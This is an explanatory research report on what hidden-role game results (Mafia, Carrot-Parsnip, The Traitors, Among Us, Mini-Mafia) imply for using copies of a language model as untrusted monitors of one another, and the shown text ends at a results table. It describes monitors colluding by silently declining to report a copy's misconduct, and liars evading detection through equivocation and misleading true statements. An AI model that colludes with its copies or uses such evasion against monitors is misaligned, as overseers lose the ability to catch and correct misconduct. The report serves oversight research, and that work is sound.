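# What hidden-role game results imply for using copies of a model to monitor one another

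## Copies as monitors, and why hidden-role games bear on them

Untrusted monitoring is a proposed safeguard for advanced AI. One AI model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's words and actions and rates how suspicious they are. The monitor is untrusted if it might itself be misaligned, meaning that it might pursue aims its developers never intended. It is often a copy of the model it watches.

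There is little direct evidence on whether a copy of a model would monitor another copy well. Some of it comes from studies in which copies of one model play Mafia, Among Us and similar games against each other. In these games, a few players lie about which side they are on and the rest try to identify them.

### What a copy is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes. To produce text, a computer combines the weights with a context, which consists of the model's current instructions, conversation and documents. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. Two copies share the same weights, but each has its own context, and nothing from one copy's session reaches the other unless someone passes text between them.

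Copies can therefore disagree. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count the minds in a language model, says that instances running at the same time have no psychological connection and can hold contradictory beliefs, even when they display the same persona. It treats this as a problem for any view that groups instances together. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a list of six things "the same AI" might mean, including the weights, the instance, the lineage and the character. Only the weights and the instance are needed to discuss monitoring. Copies have the same skills, and perhaps the same blind spots, because they share weights, but each instance has its own context, which can contain different information and, if the developer chooses, opposed instructions.

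Companies expect copies of a model to be given opposed instructions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, anticipates Claude negotiating for one person against an agent that represents someone else and may be another instance of Claude. It also covers a Claude instance that delegates work to other Claude instances, and says the one in charge should treat what they return as information, not as orders. Monitoring also gives copies opposed instructions, as when one copy is told to fix a bug and another is told to look for sabotage in the fix.

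Models are already commonly used to check their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that write a change to a program and then review the request to merge it. The paper distinguishes two ways of asking for the review. A developer can paste the change into a fresh session, which makes the reviewer a second copy of the model. Or the developer can ask for a verdict in the conversation where the model wrote the change. This second method involves only one copy and adds the hazard of self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

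### Why developers would consider one

The safer-looking choice is a trusted monitor, a model that developers have good reason to believe is not working against them, typically because it is too weak to do so effectively. That weakness is also its drawback as a monitor. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, reports that more capable monitors caught more and that more capable agents got past monitors more often. A trusted model is likely to lag behind the newest untrusted one, because a developer with a trusted model of equal strength could give that model the work instead. A copy has the same general ability as the model it watches, however capable that model becomes.

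The case for using a copy is weaker than this suggests. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it gets more computing time, so a developer can make up some of the difference in ability without using a copy. And although a copy has the same general ability as the agent, it may still miss the agent's lies, since a model could be better at lying than at detecting lies.

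*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an architecture for holding AI agents to legally defined limits, would let those limits require that the monitor run on a different model from the agent rather than on a copy. The stated reasons are that a model tends to favour its own output and that instances of one model might collude. Under this design, the monitor can narrow what an agent may do or call for further approval, but it cannot authorise anything the limits forbid. This restricts the damage a bad monitor can do, but it doesn't help with harmful acts that the limits allow. For those, a developer still has to know how often a copy would report them.

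### How a hidden-role game works

In a hidden-role game, an informed minority plays against an uninformed majority. Minority players know who their partners are and must keep this secret, while majority players know only their own roles. Players talk, accuse one another and defend themselves, then vote to remove a suspect. The majority wins by removing the whole minority, and the minority wins by surviving until it is numerous enough to take over.

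*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used typical Mafia rules. Ten language-model agents play, two as mafiosi and eight as bystanders. By day they talk and then vote, everyone can see who voted for whom, and the role of the player voted out is revealed. By night the mafia remove a player. Day and night alternate until the group has voted out both mafiosi or the mafia make up at least half of those left. Mafia was chosen because players can carry out their strategy only by talking, so skill at moving pieces or aiming weapons doesn't affect the result. A separate model that hadn't played was also given the finished transcripts and had to name the mafiosi. Its position is closer to a monitor's than any player's is, since it can't question a suspect and has no stake in the outcome.

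Rules vary a good deal between games, which affects what a score means. *Lies We Can See* (2026) lists Avalon, Werewolf, Hoodwinked, The Traitors and Among Us among the games researchers have adapted for language models. Most versions use only text, but its own game places agents in a three-dimensional world where they can mislead through movement as well as words. The Werewolf game in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) includes a seer, a player who by the usual rules can secretly learn another player's role. If the village wins with the seer's help, the win does not come from detecting lies alone.

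The deceiver is the player with the secret hostile role (mafioso, werewolf, impostor), and a detector is a player trying to identify the deceiver. Neither word implies anything about an inner life. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The definition doesn't require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals, so a copy that plays a mafioso easily fits it. The copy lies because its instructions gave it that role, so it is a stand-in for a misaligned model and not an example of one.

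In self-play, copies of one model play every role. Deceivers and detectors then have identical weights and differ only in context, as a copy and its monitor would. Self-play measures how well a model detects lies relative to how well it tells them. If the detectors do badly, the model may be bad at detecting lies or very good at telling them, and self-play alone is not enough to determine which.

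### How to read the scores

Game results and monitoring results come in different units, and a raw percentage from either can mislead.

Scores from these games should be compared with chance, the success rate of accusing players at random. In the ten-player Mafia game, two players are mafiosi, so a bystander who picks one of the nine others at random is right 22% of the time. The Werewolf game has three werewolves among nine players, so a villager who guesses at random among the other eight is right 37.5% of the time. A detector that is right 30% of the time is better than chance in the Mafia game but worse than chance in the Werewolf game. Chance is also slightly lower for an outside reader of the Mafia game, at 20%, because a bystander can rule itself out and an outside reader has to choose among all ten players.

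A monitor's catch rate should be reported with its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, because a monitor that flags everything will catch everything. METR's monitors scored each record of an agent's work from 0 to 1, and METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would cross it. At that setting, a developer with 1,000 innocent sessions would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

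AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a monitor separates bad cases from innocent ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would produce more false alarms than a developer could handle, two monitors with the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of misconduct at a 5% false-alarm rate.

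Elo ratings, which come from chess, are fitted to players' wins and losses, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a match. A player who is *d* points ahead should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. Oversight researchers also use the scale. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, cites an analysis of overseers facing systems 400 points stronger. For hidden-role games, a researcher can fit separate ratings to the same model as deceiver and as detector to express the balance that self-play measures as a number.

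### Weakness and silence

Two worries about copies as monitors pull in opposite directions.

One way a copy could fail as a monitor is weakness, meaning that it tries to detect another copy's lies but is bad at it. Shared weights give some reason to expect this, since an argument that one copy finds convincing enough to write may also convince the copy that reads it.

Monitoring could also fail through silence. If copies are very good at detecting each other's deception, a misaligned monitor might recognise a partner's work and choose not to report it. Khullar and colleagues trace this concern to earlier writing on AI safety, which imagines a model that declines to report an action as malicious because it infers that another copy of itself took it. This is called collusion, meaning a monitor's deliberate silence about misconduct it has noticed. Copies might collude without exchanging messages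 if silence is a focal point, an option that separate parties each choose because they expect the others to find it obvious.

If copies of a model are excellent at spotting each other's lies, then a copy could work as a monitor, but a misaligned copy would also have the ability it needs to cover for the one it watches. A monitor can also fail in both ways at once, by missing some lies and staying silent about some of those it detects.

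It helps to split an alarm into two steps. The monitor must notice the misconduct, which here means judge the act to be bad, and then it must report that judgement:

P(alarm given misconduct) = P(notice) × P(report given notice)

For example, a monitor that notices 90% of bad acts but reports only 30% of those it notices would raise the alarm in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases. A monitor that notices only 50% but reports 80% of those would raise it in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Out of 100 bad acts, the second monitor would catch 13 more, and the first would have to report over 44% of what it notices to match it. This calculation leaves out cases where a monitor flags a bad act by chance, without recognizing it as bad. If each monitor flags unnoticed bad acts as often as innocent work, a 5% false-alarm rate would add 0.5 percentage points for the first monitor and 2.5 for the second.

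A failure to notice is harder to tell from a failure to report in practice than in theory. METR saw monitors that read an agent's record correctly, mentioned the odd behaviour in their reviews, and then explained it away as part of the assigned task. Under the definition above, such a monitor failed to notice, because it saw the act but did not judge it bad. A colluding monitor could write the same review. The two problems need very different remedies. Better instructions or a more capable model may fix a monitor that excuses too much, but making a colluding monitor more capable would only make it better informed.

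Hidden-role games are mainly evidence about whether a monitor would notice deception. The rules reward a detector for voting out the deceiver, so a detector that notices the lie and plays to win has reason to vote accordingly. Its vote is therefore a fair but noisy record of what it noticed. The same incentive makes votes weak evidence about a monitor that would prefer to stay silent. Some researchers have begun to record beliefs and votes separately. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that asks players whom they suspect after every public statement. It puts the question to a duplicate of the player's context, so that the answer never enters the game, and then compares the stated beliefs with later votes. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations, for example to signal deception. A probe might show that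 a model represents an act as deceptive even when its written verdict leaves that out.

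## How often copies catch one another in hidden-role games

Only a handful of experiments have had copies of one model play every role and counted how often the group identified the liar. Copies of a weak model did slightly better than random guessing, but GPT-4o copies did far worse in one game. Most of the samples are small, and several better-known results do not come from games in which copies faced each other.

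This kind of work goes back at least to Hoodwinked, a text-based game from 2023. According to *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 impostors in the game lied convincingly and detection was weak.

### Carrot-Parsnip

Carrot-Parsnip is a very simple hidden-role game for five players. One player is the Parsnip and knows it. The other four are Carrots, who don't know who the Parsnip is. The players talk for three rounds, in an order that changes each round, and then vote once. Three or more votes eliminate a player. The Carrots win if that player is the Parsnip. Otherwise the Parsnip wins, including when nobody gets three votes. There are no night kills, tasks or special roles, so the Carrots can use only the conversation to identify the Parsnip.

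The game's designer chose these rules after the cheap models he or she could afford failed at a harder game, Apple-Banana. Copies of GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model) kept losing track of that game. The hidden player could guarantee a win by surviving a single elimination vote, yet it often gave itself away before that vote, so catching it took little skill at detecting lies. Honest players sometimes cast the hostile vote themselves to try to expose the real culprit, which was impossible under the rules. Carrot-Parsnip removes most of this confusion. Even so, players in early tests tended to vote out whoever spoke last in the first round, on the grounds that this player hadn't said anything yet, until the designer forbade that reasoning.

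In 250 games with GPT-4o mini in every seat, the players eliminated the Parsnip 63 times, a Carrot 166 times and nobody 21 times. The Carrots won 25.2% of the games. Eliminating a player at random would catch the Parsnip 20% of the time, and if that were the Carrots' true win rate, they would do at least this well in about 2.6% of 250-game runs.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the Carrots, because it counts the 21 games without an elimination as wrong accusations. In the 229 games where the group did eliminate someone, it picked the Parsnip 27.5% of the time and an innocent copy the rest of the time. Random picks would find the Parsnip that often in only about 0.4% of such runs, so copies of GPT-4o mini can detect each other's deception, but only slightly better than chance.

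The 27.5% is a group's hit rate, and the five players followed each other rather than judging independently. If every player had voted at random for one of the others, three votes would have landed on the same player in only about a quarter of games, but this happened in 92% of them. The liar also took part in the discussion and held one of the five votes. A monitor that reads a record alone can't copy other judges or be corrected by them, so its hit rate could be higher or lower than the group's.

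The Carrots also succeeded partly because the Parsnips lied badly. After reading a sample of transcripts, the designer concluded that Parsnips lost more often than they should have because they were too eager to accuse others. It makes sense for a Parsnip to shift suspicion onto someone else, but accusing without evidence looks suspicious. A more capable model might stop making this mistake, and then the Carrots would lose their best clue.

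The designer also tried a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a few games. As the Parsnip, it won all 10 games against Grok 4.1 Fast, an inexpensive model from xAI. The designer then changed the rules so that a game without an elimination was a draw, which seemed to make Parsnips try harder to frame a Carrot. Under the new rules, Sonnet again won all 10 games against Grok, and won 9 and drew 1 against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral. It won 5, lost 3 and drew 1 against copies of itself.

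Nine games are too few to show much about how often Sonnet catches its own copy. The Sonnet Carrots eliminated someone in eight of them and were right three times, or 37.5%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Random accusers would get at least three out of eight right about a fifth of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of games in which Sonnet catches its copy runs from about 7% to 70%, so it could be nearly useless as a monitor or quite good.

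The evidence that copies catch Sonnet more often than weaker models do is somewhat firmer. Under the same rules, Grok and Ministral never caught Sonnet in 20 games. If all three kinds of detector were equally good, a split that favoured the copies this much would occur only about 2% of the time. But the copies are both the same model as the liar and more capable than Grok and Ministral, so either difference could explain the result.

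### Whether groups of copies just suspect outsiders

The designer also ran a tournament among five cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Grok, Ministral, Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In each game, one model filled the four Carrot seats, and either the same model or another played the Parsnip. The designer ran ten games for each of the 25 combinations, 250 in all.

Grok's Carrots won 39 of their 50 games. The other four models' Carrots won 53 of 200, or 26.5%, close to the 25.2% that GPT-4o mini had won against itself. Grok did not stand out as the Parsnip, winning 32 of 50 games, behind Llama 4 Maverick's 38. The designer took Grok's results as an encouraging sign that a model can be better at detecting deception than at deceiving. The column headings in the published results assign these figures to the opposite roles, but only the reading given here fits the designer's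 discussion and the earlier GPT-4o mini result.

Differences in writing style could also explain Grok's results as Carrots. In 40 of its 50 games in that role, four copies of Grok played against one different model, which was always the Parsnip. The copies could win those games by voting out whichever player wrote differently, without noticing any deception.

To test this, the designer wrote a second version of the game in which all five players are Carrots. The right move is then to eliminate nobody, which the players can do by each voting for themselves. Four Groks and one Claude Haiku 3 played 50 games of each version. The players knew that the two versions were equally likely, but only a Parsnip, knowing its role, could tell which one it was playing. Haiku was the Parsnip in the first version and an honest Carrot in the second, so its role changed but its general writing style did not.

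| Outcome | Haiku deceptive (50 games) | Haiku honest (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Group eliminated Haiku | 23 | 5 |
| Group eliminated a Grok | 2 | 0 |
| Group eliminated nobody | 24 | 44 |

(The published counts add up to 49 in each version.)

Grok suspects outsiders. In the honest version, the Groks eliminated a player five times, and it was Haiku every time, which would happen about once in 3,000 tries if they chose among the five players at random. But they eliminated a deceptive Haiku more than four times as often as an honest one, 46% against 10%. Distrust of an outsider's style can account for roughly the 10%, but the remaining 36 points have to come from how Haiku behaved when it was being deceptive.

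When every player is a copy of the same model, nobody stands out by style. That should spare innocent players some false accusations, but it should also remove any catches that came from suspicion of an unusual style. Results from mixed tables therefore probably overstate how well copies would catch one another. Haiku 3 was also the weakest Parsnip in the tournament, so a Grok Parsnip would presumably have been harder to find even if style played no part.

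Unlike the other games, the test sometimes had no liar to find, so it gives both a catch rate (46%) and a false-alarm rate (10%), although for only one pair of models and from 50 games each. The Groks seem to have missed many liars because they didn't know whether there was a Parsnip. In the tournament, where every game had one, they caught it 78% of the time, against opponents that were on average better at the role than Haiku. A monitor usually faces the same uncertainty as in the test, since most of the work it reads is innocent.

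### The Traitors

Detectors in Carrot-Parsnip get one short conversation, whereas players in *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) build up evidence over several rounds. The rules are close to those of Mafia, but the game opens with a night instead of a day, and the ten players are divided into three traitors and seven "faithful". Each agent carries forward notes on past events and its suspicions.

Curvo ran ten games each with DeepSeek-V3 (an open-weight Chinese model), GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o. In each game, the same model played all ten seats, so liar and detector were copies. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten games.

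| Model in every seat | Faithful players' votes that hit a traitor | Traitors who survived | Agreement among faithful voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% ± 33 | 33% ± 37 | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% ± 29 | 33% ± 37 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 10% ± 9 | 93% ± 13 | 58% |

Curvo gives no chance level, but it can be calculated from the rules. By the first vote the traitors have removed one faithful player, so each faithful voter chooses among eight others, three of them traitors, and a random vote hits a traitor 37.5% of the time. On the second vote, that chance is 50% if the group first voted out a faithful player and 33% if it voted out a traitor.

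GPT-4o's 10% is far below all of these numbers. Random votes would have found traitors three or four times as often, and results varied so little between games that ten games are enough to rule out bad luck. Something in the conversation must have led the faithful copies towards innocent players.

The other two models look much better, but their results varied so much between games that the averages could easily be off by 20 points or more. Neither 56% nor 55% is clearly above chance. GPT-4o mini's 250 games of Carrot-Parsnip are better evidence that it can detect its own copies, but its advantage in those games was small.

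Curvo concludes that more advanced models may gain skill at deceiving faster than skill at detecting deception. The experiment can't establish this, because when copies of one model play each other, traitors could win through good lying or the other players' bad detection. Curvo leans towards good lying, suggesting that GPT-4o's lies are persuasive enough to mislead even other copies of GPT-4o, but also describes the model as unusually easy to deceive. Pairing GPT-4o traitors with another model's faithful players, and the reverse, would separate the two explanations. Curvo calls the results preliminary, and the experiment tested only three models, too few to establish a trend across capability levels.

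Curvo also tracked how often a lone faithful player identified a traitor before the group did. The rate was between 10% and 16% for every model, and Curvo infers that successful detection usually came from group discussion rather than one player's insight. If that holds beyond this game, a single copy monitoring alone would do worse than the group votes suggest.

### Among Us

The game Among Us adds physical evidence. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, adapted it for language models. In their version, five crewmates move around a map and complete tasks while two impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when they can. A player who finds a body or presses an emergency button starts a meeting with three rounds of discussion and a vote. The crew wins by voting out both impostors or finishing all the tasks. The impostors win by outnumbering the crew or lasting until the 50-step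 limit.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso played 400 games with two open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's much larger Llama 3.3. Each model played the crew against impostors that were copies of itself and against impostors from the other model, so two of the four pairings were self-play. Phi-4 did better as crew and Llama 3.3 did better as impostor. The researchers read this as part of a trend in which larger models are relatively better at deceiving.

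This design is better than self-play alone because each crew faces impostors from both its own model and the other one. A researcher can therefore check whether a crew does worse against its own copies than the two models' general skills would predict. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's explanation requires only a difference in skill between the two roles, not any special difficulty in facing a copy.

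Wins in Among Us measure detection imperfectly, because a crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying anyone, or lose because time runs out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count these endings separately from wins by vote, but there is no simple chance level to compare a win rate with. There is also none for the Elo ratings they fitted to 2,054 further games played by 18 different models.

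The largest set of self-play games has the same limitation. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Meta's Llama 3.2 in every seat. They played 100 games with each of 11 combinations of crew and impostor numbers, with four to eight players per game. Impostors won considerably more often than crews, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors.

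Milkowski and Weninger also looked at what was associated with crew victories. The number of discussions and the amount players said made almost no difference, so more conversation between copies of this model did little to help the honest ones. Crews that ejected more players won more often, but this result is less informative. Ejecting the impostors is one of the ways to win, so the association is partly built into the rules and doesn't show that the ejections were well aimed.

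### Results that do not come from copies

The Mafia study already described, *Hidden in Plain Text*, comes close to testing whether copies catch one another. GPT-4o played every seat in its 35 games, but a different OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts and named two suspects. The researchers removed the roles of voted-out players from the transcripts and showed GPT-4-Turbo each game up to the end of day one, then day two, and so on, for 111 readings in all. It named at least one mafioso in 52% of readings and both in 8%, compared with 38% and 2% for random guesses.

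The real advantage is probably smaller than that. The random baseline treats all ten players as possible suspects on every day. But the mafia kill only bystanders at night, and the reader's written reasoning mentions the night kills, so it could see who had died and rule those players out. A guesser who did only that would name at least one mafioso 42% of the time by day two, 46% by day three and 52% by day four. Averaged over the same mix of readings, that guesser would succeed about 43% of the time. The reader still did better than the guesser from day two onwards, scoring 51%, 69% and 78%, although only nine games lasted until day four. On day one, when it had only talk and a single vote, it scored 31%, which is below chance.

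For a developer, the rise from 31% to 78% may matter more than the average, because a monitor that sees one short exchange is in the same position as a player on day one. A model close to GPT-4o, reading from outside the game, identified GPT-4o's liars at better than chance, while GPT-4o's own players in The Traitors did very badly. The two games differ in too many ways to show that outsiders do better than copies, but the outside model's result suggests that GPT-4o's lies leave some trace in the transcript.

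The main experiment in *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) never put two copies of a model in the same game. It ran over 1,000 games, each with five different models drawn from a pool of twelve. Before each mission, the players secretly choose to cooperate or defect. They then play cards that help or harm the mission, discuss who played what, and may accuse someone.

In LieCraft, models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be better at sabotage, which is the opposite of the designer's hopeful reading of Grok's results in Carrot-Parsnip. If LieCraft's pattern is more typical, then as models improve, better lying could cancel out better detection, and copies might catch each other at about the same rate.

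WOLF can't show how often copies catch one another. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games of Werewolf in which players rated every statement for deception, but they don't name the model or models that played, so we can't tell whether liars and detectors were copies. Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The number of statements is 7,320 in the abstract but 324 in the results section, and overall accuracy is given as 52% but should be 57% according to the paper's own table of hits and misses. The benchmark for the ratings is also questionable, because a statement counts as deceptive if its speaker labelled it so, and the villagers, who had no hidden role to protect, gave that label to 107 of their 150 statements.

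Bauer's master's thesis, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (2025), studies models playing Secret Hitler, a board game in which a liberal majority and a secret fascist minority elect governments and pass policies. The experiments use a rule-driven player as a baseline, so they don't isolate copies facing copies, but they show how a group can find liars without being good at detecting lies. Models in the fascist roles often revealed hidden information by accident and couldn't keep up a deception, and their games were roughly 40% shorter than those of human players. Carrot-Parsnip's designer saw something similar in a single game between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted about an hour and ended when one player wrongly believed the game was over, gave away crucial information and soon lost.

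### What the lies look like

A detector's task would be easier if liars made false statements that someone could check. In these games they seldom do.

Milkowski and Weninger sorted deceptive remarks from their Among Us games into three kinds. Falsification is saying something false, such as claiming to have been in one room after killing someone in another. Concealment is leaving out an important fact. Equivocation is being misleadingly vague or noncommittal, such as admitting to having been near the scene but claiming not to have seen much. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the remarks, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

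The 91.2% figure calls for some caution. Google's Gemini classified the remarks, and its 86% agreement with human coders was measured on only 50 of them. The counts also appear to include crewmates, who had nothing to hide, so some of what Gemini labeled equivocation may be ordinary vagueness. The study tested only one model, Llama 3.2.

Results from other games are consistent with this, though. Olson and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify successful deceptive speech in LieCraft. Outright falsehoods made up at most 1% of that speech for eleven of the twelve models and 9% for the twelfth. Most models relied mainly on influencing what others believed, and a few mostly shifted blame onto other players.

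Golechha and Garriga-Alonso give an example of a meeting message from a Llama 3.3 impostor. The message describes one player going to a certain room and then seeming to disappear, and it includes a question about whether anyone has seen that player since. Everything in the message could be true, but the impostor's private reasoning shows that the aim was to turn suspicion on someone else. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore distinguish lying from deceiving, because a true statement made in order to mislead is deceptive without being a lie.

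A monitor that checked each sentence against the facts would pass most of this speech. It would have to judge what the speaker was trying to achieve, or notice what a player in that position should have mentioned, and honest players can also look guilty by that standard. In one Mafia game, GPT-4-Turbo named a bystander as a suspect partly because he was defensive and hinted that others were steering the discussion. Mafiosi typically behave this way, but so do innocent players when several people have just voted against them.

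Pressuring a suspect may not force a clear lie either. Milkowski and Weninger found that equivocation was more frequent in games where the group ejected more players, and they interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grew. Longer games allow more remarks and more ejections, so length alone could explain some of this pattern. Impostors who equivocated more were no more likely to win.

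## Whether the problem is sameness or skill

When copies of a model fail to catch each other lying, as copies of GPT-4o did in The Traitors, the cause could be sameness. A model might find its own kind of argument convincing, and so be worse at catching a copy than at catching a different model that lies equally well. The cause could also be skill, if the model is bad at detecting anyone's lies, or so good at lying that nobody would catch it.

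If copies fail to catch each other's deception because they are the same model, a developer could use a different model of equal strength as the monitor. But if the model is poor at detecting deception in general, switching helps only when the replacement is better at it, and a copy is as good a monitor as any other model of equal skill.

Separating these explanations requires games in which researchers change the liar and the detector independently, which self-play doesn't allow.

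### Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game Mafia to a single decision. Its version, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a random villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso and learns their role. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion, speaking in random order, and vote secretly on whom to arrest. If the vote is tied, the arrest is random. The town wins if the mafioso is arrested, and otherwise the mafia wins.

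The detective normally votes for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, so the villager decides the game. The villager knows only that it is innocent, and it has to work out which of the other two is lying. A villager that guessed at random would win 50% of its games.

In one game, GPT-5 Mini played both the mafioso and the detective, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the villager. The detective named the mafioso in its first message. The mafioso replied that the accusation was suspiciously convenient. In its last message, the villager leaned towards believing the detective but then voted to arrest the detective, and the mafia won.

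A monitor's task is usually harder than this, because no informed witness tells it who is guilty. Even in Mini-Mafia, the detective doesn't always share what it knows. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. A town can therefore lose because its detective stays silent, even if the villager is good at judging lies.

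Costa and Vicente tested ten models in 140 line-ups, with 100 games for each, or 14,000 games in all.

### A formula with no term for copies

Costa and Vicente try to predict *p*, the probability that the mafia win, from three scores for each model. They work with logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when each side wins half the time. Each model gets a deception score *m* for its play as mafioso, a disclosure score *d* for how well it conveys the truth as detective, and a detection score *v* for how strongly it responds, as villager, to the difference between *m* and *d*.

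They make three assumptions:

1. The outcome depends on *m* and *d* only through the difference *m* − *d*.
2. If the mafioso and detective are equally effective, the villager votes at random.
3. If the villager has no detection ability (*v* = 0), it also votes at random.

Write *x* for *m* − *d*. Under the first assumption, logit(*p*) is some function *f*(*v*, *x*). For small values, a second-order expansion approximates any smooth function of this kind:

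*f*(*v*, *x*) ≈ *a* + *bv* + *cx* + *ev*² + *gvx* + *hx*²

The second assumption makes *f* zero whenever *x* = 0, whatever *v* is, so *a*, *b* and *e* must all be zero. The third makes *f* zero whenever *v* = 0, so *c* and *h* must be zero too. Only *gvx* is left, and a suitable choice of scale for *v* makes *g* equal to 1. The result is:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Suppose the detective is one unit more effective than the mafioso, so that *m* − *d* = −1. The mafia then win 27% of the time if the villager's *v* is 1, and 12% if it is 2. A villager can also have a negative *v*, which means it tends to side with whoever argues worse.

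The formula uses thirty numbers, three for each model, to make a prediction for each of the 1,000 possible line-ups. It does not include whether two of the players are the same model. If copies were especially good at fooling each other, its predictions should be wrong when the villager faces a copy.

Costa and Vicente tested the formula by fitting it to 112 of the 140 line-ups and predicting the win rates for the other 28. They did this five times, so that they predicted each line-up once. They measured the error with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and observed win rates. The formula scored 0.0073, against 0.0312 for predicting 50% every time, a reduction of 76.6%.

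This is weaker evidence against a sameness effect than it may appear. A Brier score of 0.0073 means a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points. Chance variation over 100 games explains only about 30% of the squared error, so the rest could include a sameness effect of several points. Also, every line-up Costa and Vicente tested had at least two copies of the same model, so the formula has not been tested on any of the 720 possible line-ups of three different models.

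### Testing the self-play games

Costa and Vicente's published win counts allow a more direct test. They did not run it, so the calculations below are this report's own.

Five of the ten models served as liar-and-detective pairs, with one copy of the model playing the mafioso and another playing the detective. Each of the ten models took a turn as the villager with each pair, giving 50 combinations. Five of these were self-play, with one model filling all three seats.

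If sameness doesn't matter, two averages should be enough to predict a self-play result. The villager's average over all five pairs measures how good the villager is, and the pair's average over all ten villagers measures how easy the pair is to judge. The prediction is the sum of these two averages minus the average of the whole grid, which is 63.0 town wins per 100 games. For GPT-5 Mini, this gives 57.8 + 74.6 − 63.0 = 69.4. The town actually won 65 games, 4.4 fewer than predicted.

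| Model in all three seats | Town wins in 100 games | This villager's average | This pair's average | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 92 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 85.2 | +6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 67.3 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65 | 57.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 63 | 59.0 | 66.6 | 62.6 | +0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 55.6 | 50.1 | 42.7 | +3.3 |

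On average, the town did 1.7 points better in self-play than predicted, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference is within sampling noise. This figure slightly understates any real effect, because each self-play result is part of the averages used to predict it. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +6.5. These results are hard to reconcile with a large penalty for judging copies.

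The conclusion doesn't change when we account for two details of the method that could matter. First, the prediction adds the two averages, whereas the formula multiplies the villager's skill by the gap between the other two players. Roughly fitting the multiplied version to the same grid gives an average difference below one point. Second, the paper gives GPT-5 Mini's self-play result inconsistently, as 65 town wins in two tables and 72 in a third. Using 72 would raise the average difference to 2.8 points, which is still within the noise.

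The grid also shows that a self-play score can be misleading on its own. Mistral 7B had only 46 wins, but almost every villager had trouble telling its detectives and liars apart, and the ten villagers averaged only 50.1 with the same pair. The low score is therefore weak evidence that Mistral can't see through its copies. GPT-5 Mini's respectable 65 owes more to its skill as a detective than as a villager. It was the best detective in the study, and the other models did well when they had it as a witness, but as a villager it did worse than average with four of the five pairs.

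Some models were also bad at detecting lies when they weren't playing against copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 never faced another Sonnet as a villager, yet it judged correctly only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, found something similar in a tournament of ten models that excluded self-play. In most of the hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents. Models like these would be poor monitors whether or not they were watching their own copies.

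### When only the liar is a copy

In the self-play test, the villager, the liar and the truthful detective are all copies of the same model. If the model tends to believe copies of itself, the villager will be drawn towards both other players equally, so the effect will cancel out and the test will miss it.

Adding a term to the formula shows this. Let *s* be a villager's extra tendency to believe a copy of itself. If only the liar is a copy, logit(*p*) rises by *s*, which helps the mafia, and if only the detective is a copy, it falls by *s*. In self-play both are copies, so the two effects cancel. Costa and Vicente add a similar term for the mafioso's name, after finding that players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana, but they add none for copies.

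The crossed games, in which just one of the two speakers is a copy of the villager, could reveal *s*. These are the results for GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1, in town wins per 100 games:

| Villager | Copy lies, other model is detective | Copy is detective, other model lies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 65 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 69 | 83 |

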